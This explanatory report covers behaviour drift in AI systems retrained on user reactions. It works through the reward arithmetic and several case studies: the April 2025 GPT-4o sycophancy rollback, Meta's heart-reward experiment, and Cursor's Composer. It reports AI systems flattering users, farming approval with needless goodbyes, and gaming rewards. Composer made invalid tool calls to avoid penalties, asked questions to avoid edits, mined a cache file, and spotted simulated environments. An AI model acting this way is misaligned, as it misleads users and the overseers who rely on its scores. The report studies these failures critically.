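# Detecting and bounding behaviour drift in AI systems trained on user interactions

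## How does a deployed system learn from its users, and what counts as drift?

Behaviour drift is a change over time in how an AI system responds to the same kinds of request. A chatbot that used to point out flaws in business plans and now praises them has drifted, and so has a coding assistant that used to edit files and now mostly asks questions. Any AI system in public use can drift, but the risk is greatest when developers keep training it after release on records of what users did, such as giving a thumbs-up, rejecting a suggestion, complaining or returning the next morning. Training on these reactions shifts the behaviour of each new version, possibly in a direction nobody chose.

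Most of these systems are large language models. Given a text, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by drawing one token after another at random from those probabilities. The probabilities are determined by billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes. A model therefore has a distribution of answers to a question, some likely and some rare, and training on user reactions shifts that distribution. A flattering reply that used to come up one time in twenty can become the usual reply without the model acquiring any new ability.

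### The training loop

A developer serves one version of a model to users and records how they react. Software converts the reactions into labelled examples or into rewards, which are numbers the model is trained to increase. A training run then adjusts the model's weights, and the developer tests the result. If it passes, the new version replaces the old one, and its users supply the next batch of reactions. An update is one round of retraining that ends with the new version replacing the old one.

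In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a full working example at Cursor, the code editor company, where one turn of the loop takes about five hours. Such a system is unusual; *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the ordinary language model as static, gaining nothing from its users until its developer trains a successor.

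Any recorded reaction that feeds the training is a user signal. Some signals are explicit, meaning that the user knowingly rates something: a thumb, a heart emoji, a choice between two replies side by side. Others are implicit, and the developer infers approval from conduct. Cursor looks at whether an edit is still in the user's code later on and whether the next message sounds dissatisfied. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, add two more candidates from their work on Meta's chatbot, namely whether the user continues the conversation and whether the user comes back the next day. (They use the word "implicit" for emoji reactions too, because their contrast is with paid annotators who follow written guidelines.)

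Explicit signals are fairly easy to interpret but scarce. On Meta's chatbot, about one message in a thousand receives a heart. Implicit signals are plentiful but harder to interpret. The research group RLinf, in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), built an open imitation of Cursor's loop in which pressing the Tab key counts as acceptance and anything else within ten seconds counts as rejection. The system therefore records a rejection even if the programmer only looked away to answer the phone. Written follow-ups carry more information, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single message may imply several changes, each suitable under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for any lasting change.

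The way signals are converted into rewards determines much of a model's behaviour. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward for Tab, the Cursor model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is p − 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will therefore show a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance at more than 25%. If the penalty for a rejection were raised to 0.5, the threshold would rise to 40%, and the trained model would show noticeably fewer suggestions even if the users and their taste in code stayed the same.

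Where ratings are scarce, developers usually train a reward model on past ratings to predict how people would rate a response. The model can then score responses that no user has seen. Han and colleagues trained theirs to estimate the probability that a response would receive a heart. A heart is only a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for satisfaction, and the model's estimate is a proxy for the heart.

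### Turning signals into new weights

The simplest way to change the weights is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects examples of good responses, from human writers or from other models, and training makes those responses more probable. A company might use replies that its users liked as the examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a failed ChatGPT update, describes how the company fine-tunes a model and then applies reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals affect the result, so a developer can change a model's behaviour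 by adjusting them, without adding new data.

Much reinforcement learning relies on on-policy data, meaning responses from the same version of the model that is being trained. The standard method samples responses from the current version and uses their rewards to estimate how to change the weights. Each step changes the weights, so the old samples no longer come from the current model. Cursor therefore releases new versions of Tab throughout the day, because it has to put each one in front of users to find out how it behaves. Jackson and colleagues report that each step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, on a service that handles over 400 million requests a day.

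Other methods skip the reward model and train directly on recorded preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the best known, needs a better and a worse response to the same prompt. Users seldom supply such pairs and usually give a single reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites this in explaining the appeal of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). A company can use KTO with only a log of these ratings. For each rated response, KTO compares its probability under the model in training with its probability under an earlier version, the reference model. Training raises the ratio of the first probability to the second for responses that users liked and lowers it for those they disliked, with a weaker effect once the ratio has moved far enough. The method is named after the psychologists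 who argued that people feel losses more keenly than gains, and it accordingly allows a thumbs-down to count for more than a thumbs-up, although the *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives equal weights as the default.

A system can also learn from its users without ratings. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) builds on the fact that a model can often correct its answer once it sees the user's complaint. Suppose a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and objects. The method shows the model the objection along with the original question and measures how the probability of each word in the original answer changes. Training then moves each word's probability in the same direction. Applied to 14,000 logged conversations with other chatbots, the method raised one small open model's win rate on a standard test of chat quality from 49.3% to 51.9%.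 A still smaller model gained more on the same test but did slightly worse on hard technical prompts. The gains are modest, but the method matters for drift because it makes ordinary conversation usable as training data.

Before releasing a new version of ChatGPT, OpenAI tests it on fixed sets of questions, has internal experts try it, and then runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small random share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can therefore help train a version and also serve as evidence for releasing it.

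### Fast loops and slow ones, sudden drift and gradual drift

Cursor's Tab and OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a time ChatGPT's default model, are near opposite ends of the range of retraining speeds. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. The company still changes its default model in visible steps. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant arrived in May 2026 and that paying users could keep an older model for a few months. It also noted that even subtle changes in a chatbot's tone can set off a backlash.

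A rare, large update can change behaviour suddenly. Within days of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model was flattering users and endorsing their impulses so plainly that OpenAI withdrew the update. Frequent updates are prone to gradual drift, in which each version differs little from the last. As Cursor's Composer model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of risking bad edits, the share of its responses that contained edits gradually fell. The developers noticed the decline on a chart.

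How often a system is retrained only loosely predicts whether its behaviour changes gradually or suddenly. A system retrained every five hours can change abruptly if someone changes the reward, and one retrained twice a year can shift slightly in the same direction each time. Retraining frequency determines how many opportunities there are for change, but the size of each change depends on the reward and on any constraints on the training.

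### Changes that training did not cause

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, though to a user the effect looks exactly like a model that has learned something bad. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. On 26 March it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every turn, so the assistant kept losing track of why it had done things. On 16 April it added a line capping the length of replies to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. Weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with that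 line, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, patchy decline.

System prompts can change behaviour much more sharply than that. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported. Two months later a software update gave Grok outdated instructions, which were live for 16 hours according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Both explanations come from xAI, and users who see only the replies cannot check them. Prompts can also mask drift caused by training. When GPT-4o turned sycophantic, OpenAI first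 softened the behaviour with a new system prompt on a Sunday night, then began restoring the earlier weights on Monday.

Many chatbots have a memory feature that keeps notes on each user and feeds them into that user's later conversations. The same weights can therefore give two users different answers, or give one user different answers over time, which will look to that user like gradual drift. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

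OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a router that sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. The company trains this router continuously on signals that include users switching models by hand and their preferences between responses. This blurs the distinction between training and its surroundings, because both models can stay frozen while the router learns from users and changes the answers they get. The operator can also change the routing deliberately. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped the automatic switching for people on its free and cheapest plans and gave them the fast model by default, according to release notes cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

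Faults in the infrastructure that runs a model can also make its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different configuration. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. An affected user's next message was likely to go to the wrong server again, so some people got worse answers for a fortnight while others noticed nothing. Another fault inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler, sometimes excluded the most probable next word from selection. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

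Unlike these causes, which all change what users receive, sampling noise and a shifting user population change only what an observer measures. Because a model draws its words at random, the same version can answer the same question differently each time. If 5% of a version's answers are flattering, a test of 100 prompts will produce five flattering answers on average, but could easily produce anywhere from one to nine by chance. Getting three in one run and eight in another is therefore no evidence of a change.

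The population effect is easier to overlook. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions are concentrated in certain uses, including companionship and personal writing. In an invented example, companionship chats receive hearts at a rate of 0.4% and all other chats at 0.05%. If companionship grows from a tenth to a fifth of all traffic, the overall rate rises from 0.085% to 0.12%, an increase of about 40%, even though the model's weights have not changed. The same shift in users would also change the data for the next round of training, which could then change the system's behaviour.

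### How far one update moves the distribution

If training is the cause, we can calculate exactly how big a change to expect from a small preference among users under a common set-up.

Developers often restrain training by subtracting a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the new version departs from a reference model, usually the version that training started from. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write p(y) for the probability that the reference model gives response y to some prompt, and q(y) for the probability under the new version. Then

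KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ).

In words: draw responses from the new version, note for each one how many times more likely it is than before, take the logarithm, and average. The result is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Training then seeks the q that maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p),

where r(y) is the reward for response y and β is the price, in units of reward, of moving one nat away from the reference.

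*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to one, so more probability for one response means less for another. At the best q no such exchange can bring any gain, which requires r(y) − β( log q(y) − log p(y) + 1 ) to have the same value for every response. Rearranging gives

q(y) = p(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the total one. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this optimum is unique, and that it holds for each prompt separately. The result is an old one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and through control theory, and observes that the language-model literature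 largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a model gives a flattering answer to some question 5% of the time. Users slightly prefer flattery, so the flattering answer earns 0.1 more reward than the plain one, and β is 0.05. The reward difference divided by β is 2, so the odds of flattery grow by a factor of e², about 7.4. They rise from 0.053 to 0.389, which is a probability of 28%. Any more flattery would lower the average reward after subtracting the penalty. Flattering every time, for example, would add 0.095 to the average reward, but the divergence from the reference would be 3 nats, which carries a penalty of 0.15.

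The effect of a second round of training depends on which model the developer uses as the reference. If it is still the original model and the reward stays the same, the second round changes nothing. The optimum is still 28%, because the formula depends only on p, r and β, not on where the training run began. But if each new version becomes the next reference, as is natural when every round starts from the model in service, the odds are multiplied by 7.4 again each round.

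| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, original model kept as reference | 5% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Flattery, each version becomes the next reference | 5% | 28% | 74% | 96% |
| KL divergence from the previous version (second case) | – | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| KL divergence from the original (second case) | – | 0.28 | 1.66 | 2.68 |

Three rounds with a moving reference have the same effect as a single round with β cut to a third, because both multiply the odds by e⁶. Users' preference was mild and constant throughout.

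Real training runs stop short of the optimum, and the reward does not stay fixed, since users may tire of flattery once it is everywhere or come to expect it. Han and colleagues used such a penalty to keep their model near its starting point, while RLinf used none and relied on small steps. The arithmetic still shows how gradual drift can escape notice. A developer who compares each version only with the one before it would measure changes of 0.28, then 0.46, then 0.16 nats, with the smallest change in the round that brought flattery to 96%.

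## What have deployed systems learned from their users' reactions?

The best-known chatbot to go wrong through contact with its users is Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter on 23 March 2016 with the persona of a 19-year-old American. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Some users soon sent it racist and sexist messages, and Tay began posting similar ones. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack. Tay is poor evidence that a system which learns from the public will learn the worst of it, though people still cite it as proof. Many of the offensive tweets appeared because users typed "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever followed, and outsiders never found out how much of the rest it had learned.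 The cases from 2025 and 2026 are better documented, though mostly by the companies themselves.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025 OpenAI combined several changes into one update to GPT-4o. They included changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward computed from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment afterwards was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating users at the expense of truth or of their own interests.)

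A new reward can have this effect even if the old one is unchanged. OpenAI's review gives no weights, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the primary reward and 0.3 higher on the thumbs reward. If the primary reward makes up 70% of the total and thumbs 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.05 lower overall. At an even split, it scores 0.05 higher. With the penalty from the earlier calculation (β = 0.05), a flattering answer that started at 5% would fall to 1.9% in the first mixture and rise to 12.5% in the second, with no change in what users like.

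The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Results on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, the small group of users who had the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they talked about tone and style, and OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

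Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a fuller account in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. Four employees said that one candidate, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and three employees described a Slack channel that the team set up to discuss the problem. The account of return visits relies on the employees, because OpenAI's own review lists "usage patterns" among what its A/B tests measure but does not mention return visits or how much they counted.

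OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Complaints began at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI introduced the new system prompt late on Sunday and began the rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

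The model that pleased users in the A/B test drew ridicule within two days of its release. One likely reason is that a thumbs-up records one person's reaction to one reply. A compliment can please the person who gets it but look absurd when thousands of people post theirs side by side. The public complaints also came from people Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as OpenAI's most vocal users, who may differ from the people who rate replies.

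The version that OpenAI restored, a late March model that staff called GG, was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering, which includes GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it anyway because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. Altman had already received puzzling emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April update, HH, looks more like the last and largest step in a change that had been under way for at least a month than the sudden failure it is usually described as. Comparing HH with GG alone would have understated how far the model had moved. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford group on trustworthy AI, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how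 developers train models.

The explanations of the cause agree only roughly. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer review three days after the rollback ended, it said that the thumbs reward had likely amplified the problem and that other changes might also have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a firmer conclusion inside the company, that it had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, gave a different explanation, reported by The Decoder. He said developers had trained the flattery in on purpose, after people reacted badly to candid notes that the memory feature kept about them. Both explanations could be true of different months. Retraining the April version without the thumbs reward would show how much that reward contributed, but OpenAI has published no such test.

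Even if the employees' account is wrong in its details, return visits are a doubtful measure of benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and on average the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Unhappy people may simply use chatbots more, so the study does not show that heavy use caused the harm, but it does show that frequent use can accompany poor wellbeing. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to things they find useful. In October 2025 the company circulated a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The New York Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. However, HH was in service for less than a week, and the reporting cannot show that any one way of training caused those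 cases.

### Meta's heart button

Han and colleagues ran the comparison missing from OpenAI's account, using Meta's chatbot. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to a reward model's estimate of the chance that a user would react with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Training also used a helpfulness reward, learned from the preferences of paid annotators, with a fixed weight of 0.7, and a safety reward with a fixed weight of 0.3. The team randomly assigned users to the three versions and counted hearts on at least a million prompts for each.

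They had chosen hearts over thumbs because hearts correlated most strongly with retention. When the share of a new user's messages that received a heart was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. This link may not be causal, since people who like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But none of those versions had been trained to raise that score, and a predictor that works well on ordinary replies can work badly on replies that a model has tailored to it.

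| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% confidence interval | – | +0.7% to +18.7% | +18.7% to +37.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a million prompts yielded only about 1,000 for the baseline, against roughly 1,100 and 1,280 for the other two versions. Han and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals as if every prompt were independent. But they randomised users, and one user can leave many hearts, so the true intervals are probably wider. The interval for the 9.7% rise would include zero if it were just 8% wider, while the interval for the 28% rise would have to be three times as wide. It is therefore safe to conclude that heavy weighting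 raised the number of hearts, but the 9.7% rise is less reliable.

The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages of this kind of reward-model score are hard to interpret because only differences between scores have meaning. Under the standard formula, a gap of d means that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The gaps here, 0.07 and 0.25, give 52% and 56%. If the average gap held on every prompt, annotators would pick the baseline's answer over that of the most heart-driven version 56 times in 100. That loss is real, but an individual user could easily miss it. Safety violations rose by about the same amount in both versions, though some of the rise may be chance, since each version had only one training run and there is no margin of error. Still, Han and colleagues' opening claim that helpfulness and safety held up somewhat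 overstates their results.

In conversation, mostly the model's tone changed. Its replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. It also began saying goodbye more often, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. The goodbyes did not cause the goodwill, but a reward model trained on the hearts could not distinguish correlation from causation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the version trained with the most weight on hearts said farewell after each message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues classify the version with the weight of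 0.1 as free of visible reward hacking, even though its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled. Their classification seems to mean only that nobody found it repeating itself.

The OpenAI employees described almost the opposite behaviour in HH, which was too eager to keep the conversation going. Both companies rewarded approval, but users tend to give hearts at the end of a chat, while OpenAI picked HH partly because people returned to it. What a system learns from its users' approval can depend on incidental details of the interface, such as when people tend to press the button.

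The helpfulness reward might have stopped the needless goodbyes, but it applied only to other prompts. Han and colleagues trained on the three rewards as separate tasks, each with its own prompts, so a farewell in reply to a chatty message from the heart set could earn a reward without immediately reducing the helpfulness reward. They suggest that future training count hearts only among replies that already score well on helpfulness. They also found that the heart model sometimes marked down proper refusals, since users rarely reward a chatbot for saying no. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they left it largely unchanged and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

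The rise in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people already left the most hearts. The paper divides its results by use and not by kind of user, so the results would not show whether the change served some group of users badly. The heart model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the team considered it fit only for improving tone. To look for other changes, they relied on a sentiment classifier and their own reading of samples, which they admit is too coarse to catch finer shifts. They did not report whether people who got the more affectionate versions came back more or less often, and they warn that a habit of ending conversations could reduce long-term engagement. They also did not report a second round, in which the hearts would have come from users of a chatbot that already said goodbye too much.

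### Cursor's Composer

Cursor also reports gains from live training. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5 with users who let Cursor pick the model, edits persisted in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, according to Jackson and colleagues. Replies also came 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. Cursor's post omits the number of users, the margin of error and the starting rates, and does not specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If one message in ten was dissatisfied at the start and the change is relative, the drop is about three messages per thousand.

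The same post describes two ways Composer gamed its reward. The first involved tool calls, which the model uses to read files or run commands. Cursor initially discarded every training example that contained an invalid call, so these examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer came to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Training can produce this behaviour without the model planning it. Valid attempts at a hard task often fail, and training then makes them less probable. Part of the probability they lose goes to invalid calls, whose share grows with each round. Cursor's remedy was to keep the invalid calls in the data and count them as failures.

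For a similar reason, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward over code it had not written. Suppose a kept edit earned 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0. As with Tab's suggestions, the best policy would be to edit only when the chance of acceptance was above 50%, and otherwise to ask. That caution would be reasonable if needless questions were also penalised. Jackson and colleagues say that the incentive to ask never reversed because of a quirk in their reward function, and that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They changed the reward until that share was stable, but did not publish the change.

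A falling edit rate can mean that the model is being more careful or that it is avoiding work, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear and to leave code alone when the user only wants an answer. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists separate tests for ambiguous prompts and for questions that call for no editing. Tests like these can distinguish between the two explanations.

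### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores reactions. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, they write, while real users have work to do and will object, which alerts developers to each attempted hack.

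Cursor's own two examples do little to support this. Cursor caught the excessive clarifying questions by monitoring the model's behaviour, and does not say how it discovered the broken calls. It does not credit a user complaint in either case. Users' objections to the broken calls could not have reached the training, because Cursor was discarding those examples.

Cursor has also caught cheating in simulated coding tasks, which make up most of its training. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a case in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature, found a leftover cache file and worked out from it what the deleted function had looked like. In another case, the model decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a piece of outside software. Cursor found both hacks with automated monitoring tools. While training Composer 2, its researchers also saw the model put long stretches of reasoning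 into code comments and at times use only the terminal, so they added rewards to correct such habits. In both live and simulated training, Cursor seems to have caught hacks mainly because its staff monitored the model's behaviour as well as its score.

Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, then raising it leads by definition to a better model. This is correct, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want. The argument is stronger where users can check the work. A programmer whose code will not run knows it within minutes and deletes it. But a subtle fault may take weeks to surface, and Composer's loop gets most of its feedback within an hour of an edit, too early to reflect such a fault. Users are an even weaker check on flattery, because the person best placed to object is enjoying it.

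Live use has one advantage over simulation. Federico Cassano, research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and then tries tricks it has learned will work there. Training on real sessions removes the difference between the training environment and the real one. Users can also catch a fault that their ratings failed to prevent. With GPT-4o, ordinary users exposed the problem publicly within a weekend, after OpenAI's tests and A/B figures had all looked favourable. People at OpenAI learned of it by reading users' posts, while the signals used in training and in the release decision had pointed the other way.

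### Clicks and cliffhangers

Some developers have held off on reinforcement learning because of this risk. *PushGen* (2025) describes a language model that writes push notifications for videos, with clicks as the user signal. People click more when a notification mentions a pop idol's name or a specific number. The developers tried reinforcement learning and DPO, and concluded that such training can amplify this preference until the model adds attractive details whether or not the video contains them. They instead trained the model on good examples and used a reward model to choose among its candidate notifications, leaving reinforcement learning for later. In a live test, clicks on the replaced notifications still rose by 14%. Choosing among candidates also favours whatever people click on, but it can only select from what the model already writes.

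In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing". TechRound, a British technology site, quotes examples from the release notes, including "You'll never believe…" and offers that began "If you want…". A chatbot whose training favoured longer conversations might be expected to use such phrases, but they are also common in advertising and on the web, where any language model could have picked them up. Without an account of the training, the phrases are only a reason to ask OpenAI what it rewarded.

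### What the companies' figures leave open

Outsiders rarely know what a system's reward contains. In the Sequoia interview, Cassano declined to describe Composer's reward signal, saying only that live training uses signals of the user being "happy or sad" about a response. He called live training fairly inefficient for now, and Composer gets most of its ability from simulated tasks before it reaches users. Even a complete record of how Composer's behaviour has changed would therefore not show how much of the change came from users. The published hacks are also a biased sample, because a company can describe only the hacks it noticed and has most reason to describe the ones it fixed.

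A/B tests can also mislead, even when they are large and honestly run, because users change what they ask for according to the answers they get. The two versions soon face different requests (Li, 2026, *When Both Sides Adapt*). In Li's example, 100 users of each version ask for a routine email, and both versions write something usable 90% of the time. The old version's emails are mostly generic, so its users stick to routine requests, and in the next round it succeeds 83% of the time. The new version's emails are mostly excellent, so its users trust it with delicate messages that are harder to write, and its success rate falls to 72%. The new version therefore loses the A/B test, although it is at least as good on routine requests and far better on hard ones.

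The error can also be in the opposite direction. Li notes that a system can raise its score by steering people towards easier requests, and Composer's clarifying questions could similarly raise the share of edits that persist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 edits are easy and persist 90% of the time, while 20 are risky and persist 40% of the time, so 80% persist overall. If the model replaces half of the risky edits with questions, 76 of the remaining 90 persist, which is 84%. The published measure improves, but users get four fewer edits that they wanted to keep. Cursor may well have ruled this out, but its post does not say whether the model in the A/B test made as many edits as the old one.

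Jackson and colleagues at Cursor report that, after live training, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of work, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all of the gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. Cursor intended this, and programmers may be grateful for it, but someone who saw only the 28% figure would probably think the model had become much better at guessing what programmers wanted.

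All of these figures measure users' reactions rather than whether users were better off. Meta counted hearts, Cursor counted complaints and the edits that users kept, and OpenAI looked at ratings and usage. To tell whether a system wins approval by helping users or by manipulating them, researchers need to know what is good for users independently of what they click. Companies seldom know this about their customers, which is why much of the experimental work uses simulated users, whose interests researchers can set in advance.

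## Why does training for approval produce flattery and manipulation?

A person who rates a chatbot's reply is guessing whether it will do them good. They usually guess within seconds, before they have acted on the reply, and they cannot see what the software did to produce it. Many of their errors are in the same direction, because most people like to hear that they are right and that all is well, so these errors don't cancel out over millions of ratings as random ones would. Training strengthens replies that get high ratings, whether they help the person or exploit these errors. Feedback gaming is a form of reward hacking in which a system gets good ratings by influencing or misleading the rater.

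### Agreement gets better ratings

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data from Anthropic. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they found that human raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes led models to agree with users at the expense of truth.

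Flattery is harder to recognise in personal advice because there is often no fact to check. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how this affects people. On general requests for advice, 11 models endorsed the user's actions 48% more than human advisers, whose rate was 39%. (The 48 appears to mean percentage points, which would put the models at 87%.) The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing deception, lawbreaking and other harmful acts. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

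These rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticised the user, which left only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions for the median model. An earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), under the same title, shows that the models had to choose between two verdicts on the forum posts. Random choices would have sided with the poster half the time, so the 51% alone is not enough to distinguish flattery from poor judgement. The tests also date from March to August 2025, and most of those models now have successors.

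The experiments on people are stronger evidence. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where the forum had blamed them, then read a reply that sided with either them or the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute, tone also varied | Imagined dispute, supposed author also varied | Own dispute, live chat |
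|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also had more trust in the sycophantic adviser's competence and honesty. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. A warm, chatty tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or whether they would make amends. Participants thought less of a reply if they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

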